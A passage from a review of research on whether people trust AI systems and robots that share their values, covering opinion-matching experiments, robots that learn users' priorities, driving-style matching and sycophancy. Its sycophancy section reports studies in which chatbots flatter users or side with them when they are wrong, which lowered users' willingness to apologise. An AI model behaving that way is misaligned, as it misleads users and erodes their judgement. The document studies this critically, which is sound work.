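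To check that the assistant's side was clear, the researchers used 50 simulated conversations, and another AI model identified the side correctly every time. The more strongly people supported a proposal, the more they trusted an AI that argued for it (a correlation of .29) and the less they trusted one that argued against it (−.24). In a combined analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in the match between a person's view and the AI's side went with an increase of 0.22 standard deviations in trust. Because the AI's side was assigned at random, this is good evidence that its position affected how much people trusted it.

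However, the match also affected how competent the AI seemed, and by nearly as much (0.19 standard deviations). People rated its competence differently even though the same model, with the same general ability, argued both sides. Similarity in personality didn't help. The study also varied whether the AI was introverted or extroverted, and introverts trusted the introverted version less than extroverts did. This is hard to explain if people simply like machines that resemble them.

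Opinions, like preferences, are narrower than values. An AI that argues against higher taxes for the rich may match a person's opinion without sharing their reasons for it.

An AI's stated party may also affect how people respond when it agrees or disagrees with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. They randomly assigned the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant. People found the conversations less satisfying when the chatbot defied their expectations, either by disagreeing as a member of their own party or by agreeing as a member of the other. Yet these conversations did at least as well on objective measures of discussion quality. Because satisfaction differs from trust, this isn't direct evidence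 that a party label changes how much people trust an AI.

A preregistered experiment found no effect of matching health advice to people's politics. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 Americans advice about freezing eggs to preserve fertility. The advice came from a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, and was neutral, conservative (emphasising starting a family naturally) or liberal (emphasising reproductive autonomy). The effect of the wording on credibility didn't differ between Republican and Democratic voters (p = .98), whoever gave the advice.

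That result is weaker evidence against matching than the sample size suggests, because the manipulation was weak. On a five-point scale from conservative to liberal bias, the three versions' average ratings ranged only from 2.80 to 3.12, and the most common answer was that the advice wasn't biased at all. Participants who didn't notice a political slant couldn't have preferred the advice for matching their own politics. Participants also rated the adviser's competence only once, after reading about two other health problems, so the study can't show whether the wording changed how competent it seemed.

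### Do people follow an AI that shares their values?

Most of these experiments measured what people said, but Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured decisions in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* They asked people which patients should receive kidneys and randomly assigned them to receive no AI advice, advice from an AI with similar ethical values, or advice from one with dissimilar values. The dissimilar AI had a larger overall effect on people's decisions, but when a person and the AI disagreed, the person was more likely to switch if the AI's values were similar to theirs.

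An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose each AI advises a person on 100 cases. The similar AI disagrees with the person on ten, and the person switches to its answer on four. The dissimilar AI disagrees on 50, and the person switches on ten. The dissimilar AI changes more decisions, but the person switches in only 20 per cent of disagreements with it, compared with 40 per cent for the similar AI.

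People may defer more often to an AI with similar values without trusting it more. A person and an AI with similar priorities will mostly disagree about close cases, such as two patients of nearly the same age and health, where the person had little preference. A dissimilar AI will also disagree about cases that seem obvious to the person. This explanation is consistent with Narayanan and colleagues' finding that the effect came from the values the AI showed in its recommendations, not from people perceiving it as similar. A better test would have a similar and a dissimilar AI give the same advice against a person's first choice on the same case, then compare how often people switch.

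Persuasion is also an imperfect measure of trust. Eder and colleagues found that people considered an AI that agreed with them more persuasive, but changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. People who already agree with an AI have less room to change their opinions, so this doesn't show that people rely more on an AI they trust less. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, found that describing a language model as politically biased made it less persuasive. The main outcome was whether people still believed a misconception, so the experiment doesn't directly show how the description affected their trust.

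### How much of the evidence is causal?

Causal evidence that people report more trust in a machine that makes the moral choice they would make or argues for their political opinion comes mainly from experiments by Yokoi and Nakayachi and by Eder and colleagues, who controlled whether the machine agreed with the participant. The evidence about broad values, such as security and benevolence, is still correlational, because the surveys did not manipulate value similarity and the hostage study failed to create the differences it intended.

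The correlations between perceived similarity and trust probably overstate how much shared values raise trust. Perceived similarity accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in trust in the hostage study, but the assigned match in the experiment by Eder and colleagues accounted for only about 5 per cent (0.218 squared). Part of this gap may be due to differences in the tasks and questionnaires. Some gap is still likely, because people's ratings of similarity can also reflect a habit of rating generously or approval of the advice, neither of which can affect an assigned match.

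The experiments also don't show why a match raises trust. Giving every agent the same facts or the same language model keeps actual ability roughly constant, but people may still infer ability from agreement. If that inference explains the whole effect, shared values still cause trust, but only by making the AI seem more competent. For example, if a robot recommended the gear a rescue worker already wanted to wear, he would trust it because he thought it had judged the danger correctly, whether or not he believed it cared as much as he did about avoiding burns. This explanation would be awkward for the Swiss model, which treats value similarity and performance as separate reasons to cooperate.

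## What happens to trust when an AI learns a person's priorities?

In the experiments on moral dilemmas and political opinions, each machine took a fixed position that either matched the participant's or didn't. A robot that works with one person for a while could instead work out that person's priorities from their choices and adopt them. Shreyas Bhat, Joseph Lyons, Cong Shi and Jessie Yang built a simulated robot that does this and measured whether people trusted it more.

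### Forty sites and one trade-off

The task is a later version of the town search in which a drone advised participants at 100 houses. Participants again play a soldier. This time they have 25 minutes to search 40 sites, and sending the armoured vehicle takes about 15 seconds. The drone only reports the chance of a threat, and a separate "intelligent agent" recommends sending the vehicle or going straight in. As before, participants lose five points of health if they meet a gunman without the vehicle, and they rate their trust in the recommendations after every site.

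"Values" here means a single number, *w*, which is the weight that a person or robot puts on health. The remaining weight (1 − *w*) goes on time. Someone with a *w* of 0.7 puts more than twice as much weight on health as on time. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, accordingly describe value alignment as goal alignment within a task. A robot could match a soldier's *w* exactly and share none of his other priorities.

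### When do different weights lead to different advice?

Bhat and colleagues first simulated the task with artificial people. In the simulation, an injury and the delay from using the vehicle each cost 10 points, which each side multiplies by its own weights. If *d* is the chance of a threat, then

expected loss from going straight in = 10 × *w* × *d*

loss from using the vehicle = 10 × (1 − *w*)

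The vehicle is the better choice if the first loss is larger than the second, which works out as

*w* > 1 ÷ (1 + *d*)

| Chance of a threat | Vehicle is better if *w* is above | Person with *w* = 0.7 wants | Robot with *w* = 0.5 recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.77 | Going straight in | Going straight in |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | The vehicle | Going straight in |

Neither the person's weights nor the robot's change between the two rows, but the difference between the person's and the robot's weights affects the advice only when the risk is high. Since *d* can't be more than 1, the threshold never falls below 0.5, so this robot never has a reason to recommend the vehicle. The person wants the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 0.43.

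A more cautious person, with a *w* of 0.9, would disagree with the robot even when *d* is 0.3. But the simulated people judge advice by its outcome, as in the Beta model. Going straight in turns out well at seven in ten sites when *d* is 0.3, compared with three in ten when it is 0.7, so in the safer town the robot can keep this person's trust despite the disagreement.

The full simulation adds a scan of each site. The value of *d* sets how many sites contain a threat, and the scan gives each site its own reading, most often near 0.1 if the site is empty and near 0.9 if it contains a threat. The person at 0.7 and the robot at 0.5 will mostly agree about the empty sites and disagree about the dangerous ones, so they will disagree more often in a more dangerous town.

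The results fit this reasoning. Trust at the end of a mission was lowest when a cautious person had a risk-taking robot, or the reverse, and mismatches lowered trust more when 70 per cent of sites were likely to contain a threat than when 30 per cent were. Adapting to the person made no clear difference for people whose *w* was below 0.5, because a robot with a *w* of 0.5 already gave them the advice they wanted. Bhat and colleagues conclude that value alignment is necessary for trust only when the risk is high.

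That conclusion depends on an injury being as bad as a delay. If an injury is *k* times as bad, the threshold becomes 1 ÷ (1 + *k* × *d*). In the experiments described below, using the vehicle takes 1 per cent of the available time, and an injury removes five points of health. If those points are out of 100, *k* is 5. The person at 0.7 would then want the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat was above 0.09, and the robot at 0.5 would recommend it above 0.20, so they would disagree only at fairly safe sites. Different weights matter when the decision is close, which can happen at low risk if injuries are serious.

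The simulation also can't show that real people behave this way, because the researchers programmed its artificial people to follow the Beta model, although their trust settings came from participants in the earlier town search.

### How a robot with the right weights can lose trust

The Beta model implies that a robot can lose a person's trust even when it shares their exact priorities, if its cautious advice turns out to be unnecessary. In the simulation, trust was indeed generally very low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious, because the robot chose actions based on expected outcomes while the person judged them by actual outcomes.

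Bhat and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should perhaps copy an extremely cautious person's priorities only in part. This would be an odd way to earn trust, because the person would approve of the bolder advice only afterwards. It seems better to help people judge the decision instead of the outcome. The screen where participants rated their trust was a step towards this, since it showed the chance of a threat and the recommendation next to what had happened.

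### Learning a weight from one choice

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the software searches for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. The Bayesian version gives every possible reward weight a probability. After each choice the person makes, it raises the probability of the weights that made that choice likely and lowers the others.

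The robot needs some model of how people choose. Bhat and Shi keep the assumption that people follow advice with a probability equal to their trust, and add that people who decide for themselves usually pick the option with the lower expected loss. A number called the rationality coefficient sets how reliably they do so. At 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost never pick the worse option. When someone decides alone with a coefficient of 1, the chance of choosing the vehicle is

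1 ÷ (1 + e^(loss with the vehicle − expected loss without it))

Suppose a robot bases its advice on a weight of 0.5, and its software treats 0.5 and 0.7 as equally likely to be the person's weight. The chance of a threat is 0.7 and the person's trust is 0.5. The robot recommends going straight in, but the person sends the vehicle.

| | If the person's *w* is 0.5 | If the person's *w* is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
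| Expected loss from going straight in | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Loss from using the vehicle | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Chance of choosing the vehicle when deciding alone | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| Chance of deciding alone *and* choosing the vehicle | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Probability of this weight before the choice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of this weight after the choice | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The last row comes from dividing each chance in the fourth row by the row's total; for example, 0.43 ÷ (0.09 + 0.43) = 0.83. An adaptive robot then uses the average of the possible weights, here about 0.67, as its own weight.

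A robot of this kind learns less from a person who follows its advice than from one who overrules it, because the person who follows it may be doing so out of trust. In the same example, going straight in would have lowered the probability of 0.7 from 0.50 to only 0.38. If the person's trust had been 0.9, it would have fallen only to 0.48.

A soldier can also make the robot's estimate of his priorities less accurate by overruling it. He may send the vehicle because he doubts the drone's scan, but the software will raise its estimate of how much he values his health, because that is the only number it can adjust.

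### What happened with real people

Bhat and Shi report two experiments with students at the University of Michigan. Each student completed three missions, each with a different version of the agent, and the order varied between students.

- The **non-learner** used a fixed weight and assumed that the student shared it.
- The **non-adaptive learner** estimated the student's weight and used it to predict their trust and choices, but still based its advice on its own fixed weight.
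- The **adaptive learner** estimated the student's weight and adopted it.

The experiments differed in the agent's starting point. For 24 students, the agent began by treating all weights as equally likely. The agents that didn't adapt had their weights set by the same uniform distribution, whose average is 0.5. For another 30 students, the agent began from an "informed prior", an estimate of how weights were distributed among earlier participants from the same population, which leaned towards saving health.

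| Starting point | Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (24 students) | Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| | Trust after the last site (0–1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| | Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| | Intention to rely on the agent (1–7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| | Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |
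| Informed (30 students) | Average trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| | Trust after the last site (0–1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| | Intention to rely on the agent (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| | Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

With the uniform start, students' average trust in the adaptive agent was more than a standard deviation higher than in the non-learner. Muir's trust questionnaire also showed higher trust in the adaptive agent. Students found the work less frustrating with the adaptive agent and thought they had done better. Their actual performance, which combined the health and time they had left according to their own stated preferences, didn't differ significantly.

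With the informed start, adapting did not increase trust. The only significant difference was that students intended to rely *less* on the adaptive agent than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that the agent had little left to learn, and that its small adjustments made it harder to predict. Chance could also explain the result, because they compared the agents on seven measures. If the measures were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be about 30 per cent. But the adaptive agent also had the lowest average on Muir's questionnaire and for performance, though neither difference was significant. Perhaps 40 erratic human choices moved the agent's weight away from a starting estimate that was already good.

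A fixed agent with a good starting weight also earned more trust (0.73) than an agent that had to learn from nothing (0.65). Different students took part in the two experiments, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, a designer who knows roughly what most users want may gain more by setting the weight well than by having the agent learn it from each user.

These results appear in print more than once. The 2024 chapter that describes the simulation also presents the data from the 24 students, so it isn't a replication. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports earlier results from 12 engineering students in a study with the same design, before the researchers had finished collecting data. Those 12 are probably among the 24.

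### Shared values, or advice people already favoured?

Students with the uniform start may have trusted the adaptive agent because they could tell it gave health as much weight as they did. A simpler explanation is that it recommended what they were going to do anyway.

Bhat and colleagues' account supports the simpler explanation. They report that the display usually gave students enough information to decide for themselves, so students made very similar choices whichever agent they had. Only the adaptive agent learned to match those choices, which would explain why trust and agreement rose so much while performance barely changed. The agents' priorities caused the difference in trust, since the researchers controlled them, but probably did so through the advice the agents gave. The researchers did not ask students what they thought the agent's priorities were.

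One test would add an agent that predicts each student's next choice from their past ones, without estimating any weights. If students trusted this agent as much as the adaptive one, agreement would be enough to explain the result. A second test would hide the drone's reading once the agent had learned a student's weight. Students could then no longer tell which option they favoured, so their trust would have to depend on the agent's record and on what they believed about its priorities.

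It is also unclear whether the agent had to match each student's own priorities. Most people in this task care more about health than time, so an agent that weighed the two equally was probably too reckless for nearly everyone. The adaptive agent may have gained trust just by becoming more cautious. The experiment with the informed start supports this explanation, because an agent with a typical student's priorities did as well as one that learned each student's own. A useful control would give each student an agent that had adapted to someone else, to see whether they trusted it just as much.

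The fixed agents may have had the wrong penalties for injury and delay as well as the wrong weights. If they treated an injury and a delay as equally bad, as in the simulation, they would have recommended the vehicle too rarely even for a student who weighed health and time equally. Under the experiment's scoring, and again assuming 100 points of health, that student should use the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above one in five. An agent that never recommended it would be bad at the task, whatever its values. Before each mission, students rated how much they cared about health and time, but the researchers don't report how close the learned weights came to those ratings. That comparison would help show whether the adaptive agent had learned the students' priorities or had merely corrected for a poor estimate of the penalties.

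### Cars that drive like their owners

Driving style offers a better test of personal matching, because some people prefer speed. *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust* compared careful and aggressive drivers' trust in careful and aggressive automated cars. Aggressive drivers trusted aggressive cars more than careful drivers did, so the match made some difference. But both groups trusted careful cars more. On average, aggressive drivers would therefore have trusted a car that copied their style less than a careful car.

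People may not want a car to drive the way they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive through a simulated town and along an expressway. In a later session, the students rode in simulated cars that drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers did not tell them that one style was theirs, and had changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to make it harder to recognise.

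The students generally preferred a more defensive style than their own, though the difference was clear in only two of the four driving tasks. In each task, 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify their own style, yet at least 80 per cent preferred the style they *thought* was closest to theirs. The style they thought was theirs had a correlation of .86 with the style they preferred, but only .40 with their actual style. Liking a ride may have led students to believe it resembled their own driving. The sample was small, and the students rated their preference rather than their trust.

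Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that what people do reveals what they want, but Basu and colleagues point out that drivers can demonstrate how they drive and may be unable to demonstrate how they want to be driven. The town search avoids this problem because the student makes the same decision that the agent advises on. An AI would still face the problem if it learned from how someone writes their own emails and then wrote to that person's clients unsupervised.

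*MAVERIC* (2023) describes a system that can copy a driver's style and then make it more cautious or more aggressive. It learned from 30 people in a driving simulator, and another 24 tested it. It reproduced each tester's usual speed with about 94 per cent accuracy. Even so, more than a quarter of the testers preferred a more cautious car than the copy, and more than a fifth preferred a more aggressive one. Conscientious people tended to trust the cautious version more, while people who said they liked driving fast tended to trust the aggressive one more.

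The same paper reports a correlation of .16 (*p* = .001) between trust in a car and how similar its driving seemed. These figures are inconsistent, because a correlation of .16 across 96 ratings would have a *p* value of about .12. If the correlation and the number of ratings are correct, the link could easily be due to chance.

Results from two other driving studies seem to conflict. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) found that the gap between a person's driving style and the car's did not affect how much trust grew. But Bhat and colleagues report that in *Toward Adaptive Driving Styles for Automated Driving with Users' Trust and Preferences*, by Natarajan, Akash and Misu (2022), people trusted cars more when the cars kept adapting to their changing preferences. Both findings can be true if passengers care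 whether the car drives the way they want, but don't much mind if that differs from how they drive themselves.

Trust may also change what people want. *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?*, an experiment with 36 people by Lee, Dong and colleagues, found that participants who trusted automated vehicles more preferred more aggressive driving and tried to take control less often. If trust makes people prefer more aggressive driving, the preferences a car is learning will change as their trust changes. The car will also seem to have earned trust by driving aggressively, when the trust may have come first.

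As of April 2026, it was still unclear whether the automated driving styles people choose match the way they drive by hand, according to *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Shah, Weber and Luedtke of the German Aerospace Center.

### When the person and the robot both learn

The agent in the town search learned by watching students who weren't trying to teach it. People who know that a robot is learning from them can choose actions that make their priorities obvious. A worker might put on protective gear at a door that is almost certainly safe, just to show how much he minds being burned. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models this as a cooperative game in which the person acts partly as a teacher and the robot interprets their actions as lessons. A robot that didn't expect to be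 taught might conclude that the worker wanted the gear everywhere.

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested learning in both directions between people and robots, with 135 participants. Each participant commanded three robot scouts that were looking for a safe path across an unknown map. The participant received weights for four goals (saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources), but the scouts did not. The scouts proposed moves, the participant accepted or rejected each one, and the scouts revised their estimate of the weights. Their software assumed that people tend to accept proposals that fit the weights, and that people choose the combination of answers that reveals most about the weights.

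The researchers randomly assigned participants to see only the proposals, proposals with a one-sentence reason, or proposals with a full account of their benefits and drawbacks and the scouts' current priorities. The scouts used the same learning software in all three groups, but their estimates matched the true weights better when they gave reasons. The rank correlations were about 0.2 without reasons, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. This means that, if ties are ignored, the scouts put about 60, 70 and 75 per cent of pairs of goals in the right order. Presumably people who knew what a proposal was for gave more informative answers. People who saw reasons also became better at estimating the scouts' priorities as the game went on, while those who saw only proposals did not.

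Trust, however, didn't differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants had little reason to distrust the scouts, which always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. Participants were also given the weights in their instructions, so a scout that wasted time was annoying but didn't threaten anything they personally cared about. In the town search, students set their own priorities, and the fixed agents never adapted to them. Given these differences, the result doesn't contradict the findings of Bhat and Shi, but it does indicate that better alignment doesn't always raise trust.

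Studies like these are rare. In their 2025 review, McKinlay and colleagues found only two papers in which people explored parts of a system or interacted with it to assess alignment. They also write that researchers don't yet understand well how continued interaction between people and machines changes alignment.

The learning method from the town search shows how such interaction could go wrong. Suppose a person with a *w* of 0.7 trusts a robot at 0.9 and follows its advice to go straight in at ten sites where the chance of a threat is 0.7. If the robot's software uses the correct trust value, the probability it gives to a *w* of 0.7 falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If it uses a trust value of 0.5 instead, it attributes too much of the person's compliance to agreement with the advice, and the probability falls below 0.01. The software would then treat it as almost certain that this person cared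 no more about health than about time, and the robot would keep recommending that they go straight in.

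## Do people trust an AI because it agrees with them, and should they?

The students in the town search trusted the adaptive robot more, probably because it recommended what they were going to do anyway. Their results barely improved. People may want an AI that makes the decisions they would make, or one that bases its decisions on the same values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two possibilities in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*.

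### Matching the decision or the reasons

Park and colleagues had 121 people in the US and UK fill in a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and then read eight everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma set two of Schwartz's values against each other. In one, a best friend's 30th birthday party clashes with preparing for an important presentation at work. The researchers assumed that someone who rates benevolence above achievement would favour the party. That person saw replies from three chatbots, which in outline were:

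- **Both matched:** go, because your friend needs you there.
- **Decision only:** go, because handling competing demands well builds your reputation.
- **Reasons only:** stay at home, because you can't be a good friend when you're exhausted.

Each chatbot kept to its pattern through all eight dilemmas. After each dilemma, participants chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision. They then chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what any adviser would say. They could consult an adviser, let it draft a message, or let it act for them, for example by sending an apology or dividing $1,000 among charities. This time they could also refuse all three.

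| Choice | Both matched | Decision only | Reasons only | Refused all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask about a dilemma | 31% | 29% | 40% | Not offered |
| Consult on a personal message | 41% | 30% | 29% | 11% |
| Consult on a task affecting others | 34% | 30% | 36% | 13% |
| Draft advice to a friend | 38% | 32% | 29% | 27% |
| Act on a personal message | 34% | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| Act on a task affecting others | 32% | 34% | 34% | 40% |

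Park and colleagues conclude that people seeking advice prefer an adviser that shares their reasons but recommends a different decision. They also conclude that this preference weakens when people consider using the same advisers for new tasks.

### Three advisers but only two decisions

The first conclusion is doubtful because two of the three advisers always recommended the same decision. People who wanted that decision could choose between two advisers, while people who wanted the other had only one. Suppose participants cared only about the decision, 60 per cent wanted the one their values were supposed to favour, and those people picked at random between the two advisers that recommended it. The reasons-only adviser would get 40 per cent of the choices and the others 30 per cent each, which is almost exactly what happened. The most frequently chosen adviser would then be the one recommending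 the less popular decision.

The clearest test of whether shared reasons matter compares the two advisers that agreed with the participant's decision. The one that also shared the participant's reasons was ahead by only 1.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .54).

That doesn't prove reasons are unimportant, because participants may not have noticed the difference. The researchers asked other people to compare replies that recommended the same decision and rate how different the reasons were. The average rating was 3.02 out of 5, and only 24 per cent of ratings were 4 or 5.

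Park and colleagues also wrote a fourth reply to each dilemma, which recommended the other decision for the other reasons, but each participant saw only three. Showing all four would help settle the matter. If people choose by decision alone, the reasons-only adviser should lose half its support to the fourth reply, falling from 40 per cent to about 20. If they want a different conclusion based on their own values, it should keep most of its support.

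Participants also never said which decision they favoured; the researchers inferred it from the questionnaire. But a person's general priorities are a weak guide to what they want in a particular case. In another dilemma, a pianist's friend pays other performers at her charity events but expects the pianist to play for free. Someone who puts benevolence first might still want to charge the friend.

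Most participants (88 per cent) put concern for others above personal success and power, so in half the dilemmas the reasons-only adviser told most of them to do the more self-interested thing, such as charging the friend or taking a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics, and gave them an unselfish reason for it. Its lead was larger in these dilemmas than in the others. Some participants may have liked it because it made the choice they already wanted sound generous, which would be closer to flattery than to a useful challenge.

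### What people would let an adviser do

For the new tasks, the gap between the "both" and "reasons only" advisers moved 12.9 points in favour of "both". Vote splitting could explain this shift too. Participants no longer saw any decisions, so they couldn't choose an adviser for the decision it recommended. The "reasons only" adviser would therefore have lost its advantage even if nobody cared more about decisions than before. The "both" adviser led by only 6.0 points on the new tasks, which was not statistically significant.

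That lead also did not grow as the AI gained control. It was 6.7 points when participants considered consulting an AI, 8.9 when they considered letting it draft and 1.6 when they considered letting it act for them. In the last case, they chose the three advisers about equally often.

Refusals changed much more. Participants turned down all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about consulting, 27 per cent about drafting and 38 per cent about acting. The comparison between consulting and acting is more reliable than those with drafting, because it covers the same six tasks. The drafting tasks were different, and refusing a draft meant that participants wrote the message themselves. However, the questions about consulting and acting appeared on the same screen, which may have encouraged people to answer them differently.

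People with stronger priorities refused more often. Among the third of participants whose values differed most in importance to them, 41 per cent of drafting choices were refusals, compared with 16 per cent among the third whose values differed least. Two of the three advisers argued from the participant's own priorities, so if shared values were enough to earn an adviser a role, people with the strongest priorities should have been the most willing to give one. They may have refused more often because they had firmer ideas about what to write.

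The study measured choices rather than trust, and a person might consult an adviser they distrust just to hear the other side. Letting the AI send an apology for them is closer to trust, because it makes the person vulnerable to what the AI writes, but no apologies were actually sent.

### An AI that takes the user's side

In the dilemmas, nobody told participants that they had behaved badly. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter people or agree with them even when they are wrong, and research on it covers conversations in which the user has more to defend.

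*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified or to one instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

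People who talked to the agreeable model trusted it more, rating both its competence and its moral character more than 0.4 points higher on Malle and Ullman's 0-to-7 measure. They were also more willing to use it again. On seven-point scales, they rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or change their behaviour.

These differences don't show how much of the trust came from agreement, because the experiments had no neutral AI to compare against. The other model condemned people's behaviour, so the differences may come as much from trust it lost as from trust the agreeable model gained. We also don't know who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels, so the agreeable model may sometimes have been right.

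The other two experiments are clearer on that point. Participants imagined being someone that readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. They trusted the source more when it took their side. They then wrote to the other person in the story, and 50 per cent of those who had read the supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest.

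Agreement is a good reason to trust an adviser only if the adviser would have disagreed had the user been wrong. Cheng and colleagues gave 2,000 posts from the same forum, all by people whom its readers had judged to be in the wrong, to 11 models available in 2025. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases. Suppose half the people who ask such a model for a verdict are in the right, and it supports 90 per cent of those. (Both figures are invented.) If it also supports 51 per cent of the people who are in the wrong, then

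chance that a supported user is right = 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.255) = 0.64

The model's support raises the chance that the user is in the right from 50 per cent to only 64 per cent. If it supported just 10 per cent of the people in the wrong, the chance would be 90 per cent. A user who sees only the verdict can't tell which kind of model produced it. The user can check by describing the quarrel again from the other person's side and seeing whether the model supports that person too.

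An AI that shared a user's values would sometimes tell them that they had fallen short of those values. For example, it would tell someone who cares about loyalty that skipping the party was disloyal. A rise in trust after an AI agrees with a user is therefore a poor sign of shared values, and developers should be careful about treating it as success. Participants also rated the agreeable replies as better in quality, so training models on users' ratings may unintentionally make the models more sycophantic.

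### When do users notice?

People seem to notice sycophancy more readily when they can check what the AI tells them. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) tested a model that went along with people's factual beliefs even when they were false. People using this model acted as if they trusted it only 58 per cent of the time, and their stated trust fell, while stated trust rose in the comparison group. The study had only 100 participants, so its estimates are imprecise. Users can look up a factual claim, but they have no similar way to check whether someone was right to leave a friend off a guest list.

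Open flattery can also make people trust an agreeable AI less. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025), 224 people talked to a model that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either moved towards the user's position or kept its own. Moving towards the user's position made the complimentary model seem less authentic and lowered trust in it, but raised trust in the neutral model. Some of that gain may be reasonable, since good advisers also change their minds when they hear a good argument. But users can't easily tell whether an AI was persuaded or would have agreed with anybody.

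In the experiments on personal conflicts, participants often called the agreeable AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reports that participants mentioned objectivity about as often when the model supported them as when it condemned them. People who saw the source as more objective were also more influenced by its agreement.

Lower trust doesn't necessarily protect people from being swayed by an AI that agrees with them. In one of the two experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but the experiment detected no difference in how much its agreement affected their judgement.

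In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning would help. All 2,610 participants used the same agreeable version of GPT-4o to discuss a real conflict. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The simplest banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI, and it had no detectable effect. The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

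Both stronger warnings lowered trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither clearly changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People also felt as understood and cared for as they did without a warning. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the influence may work through those feelings, which would fit earlier research showing that flattery still affects people who recognise it as insincere.

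The evidence that warnings leave judgement unchanged is weaker than the paper's title implies. The researchers decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's sense of being in the right, the likely range for the strongest warning includes improvements of up to 0.20, so the result is inconclusive by the researchers' own rule.

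By a rough calculation from Cheng and colleagues' published margins of error, the agreeable model raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with the condemning one, and people's sense of being right by about 0.6. The two stronger warnings therefore removed between a third and two-thirds of the extra trust. Even an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations in judgement would be small, removing only about a third of the model's effect. A designer who tested a warning by asking about trust would therefore overestimate how well it protected people's judgement.

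### When is trust based on shared values justified?

Manzini and colleagues argued in 2024 that trust in an AI assistant is justified only if the assistant is competent, meaning able to do what the user depends on it to do, and aligned, meaning that it acts in line with the user's interests and values. Other accounts list more qualities. Malle's, as Mehrotra and colleagues describe it in their review of AI trustworthiness, covers competence, reliability, transparency, benevolence and ethical integrity. The first two fall roughly under competence and the last two under alignment, while transparency helps people judge the other four.

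A simple model shows why neither quality is enough alone. Suppose an AI always chooses between two options. Let *c* be the chance that it picks the option that best serves its own priorities, and *s* the share of decisions in which the user's priorities favour the same option. If its mistakes are equally common whether or not the two sets of priorities conflict, then

chance that its choice suits the user = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *s*)

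The second part of the formula covers cases where an AI with different priorities makes a mistake that happens to suit the user.

| AI | *c* | *s* | Choices that suit the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned but incompetent | 0.60 | 0.95 | 59% |
| Competent but misaligned | 0.95 | 0.60 | 59% |
| Good at both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Incompetent, with mostly opposed priorities | 0.60 | 0.30 | 46% |
| Competent, with mostly opposed priorities | 0.95 | 0.30 | 32% |

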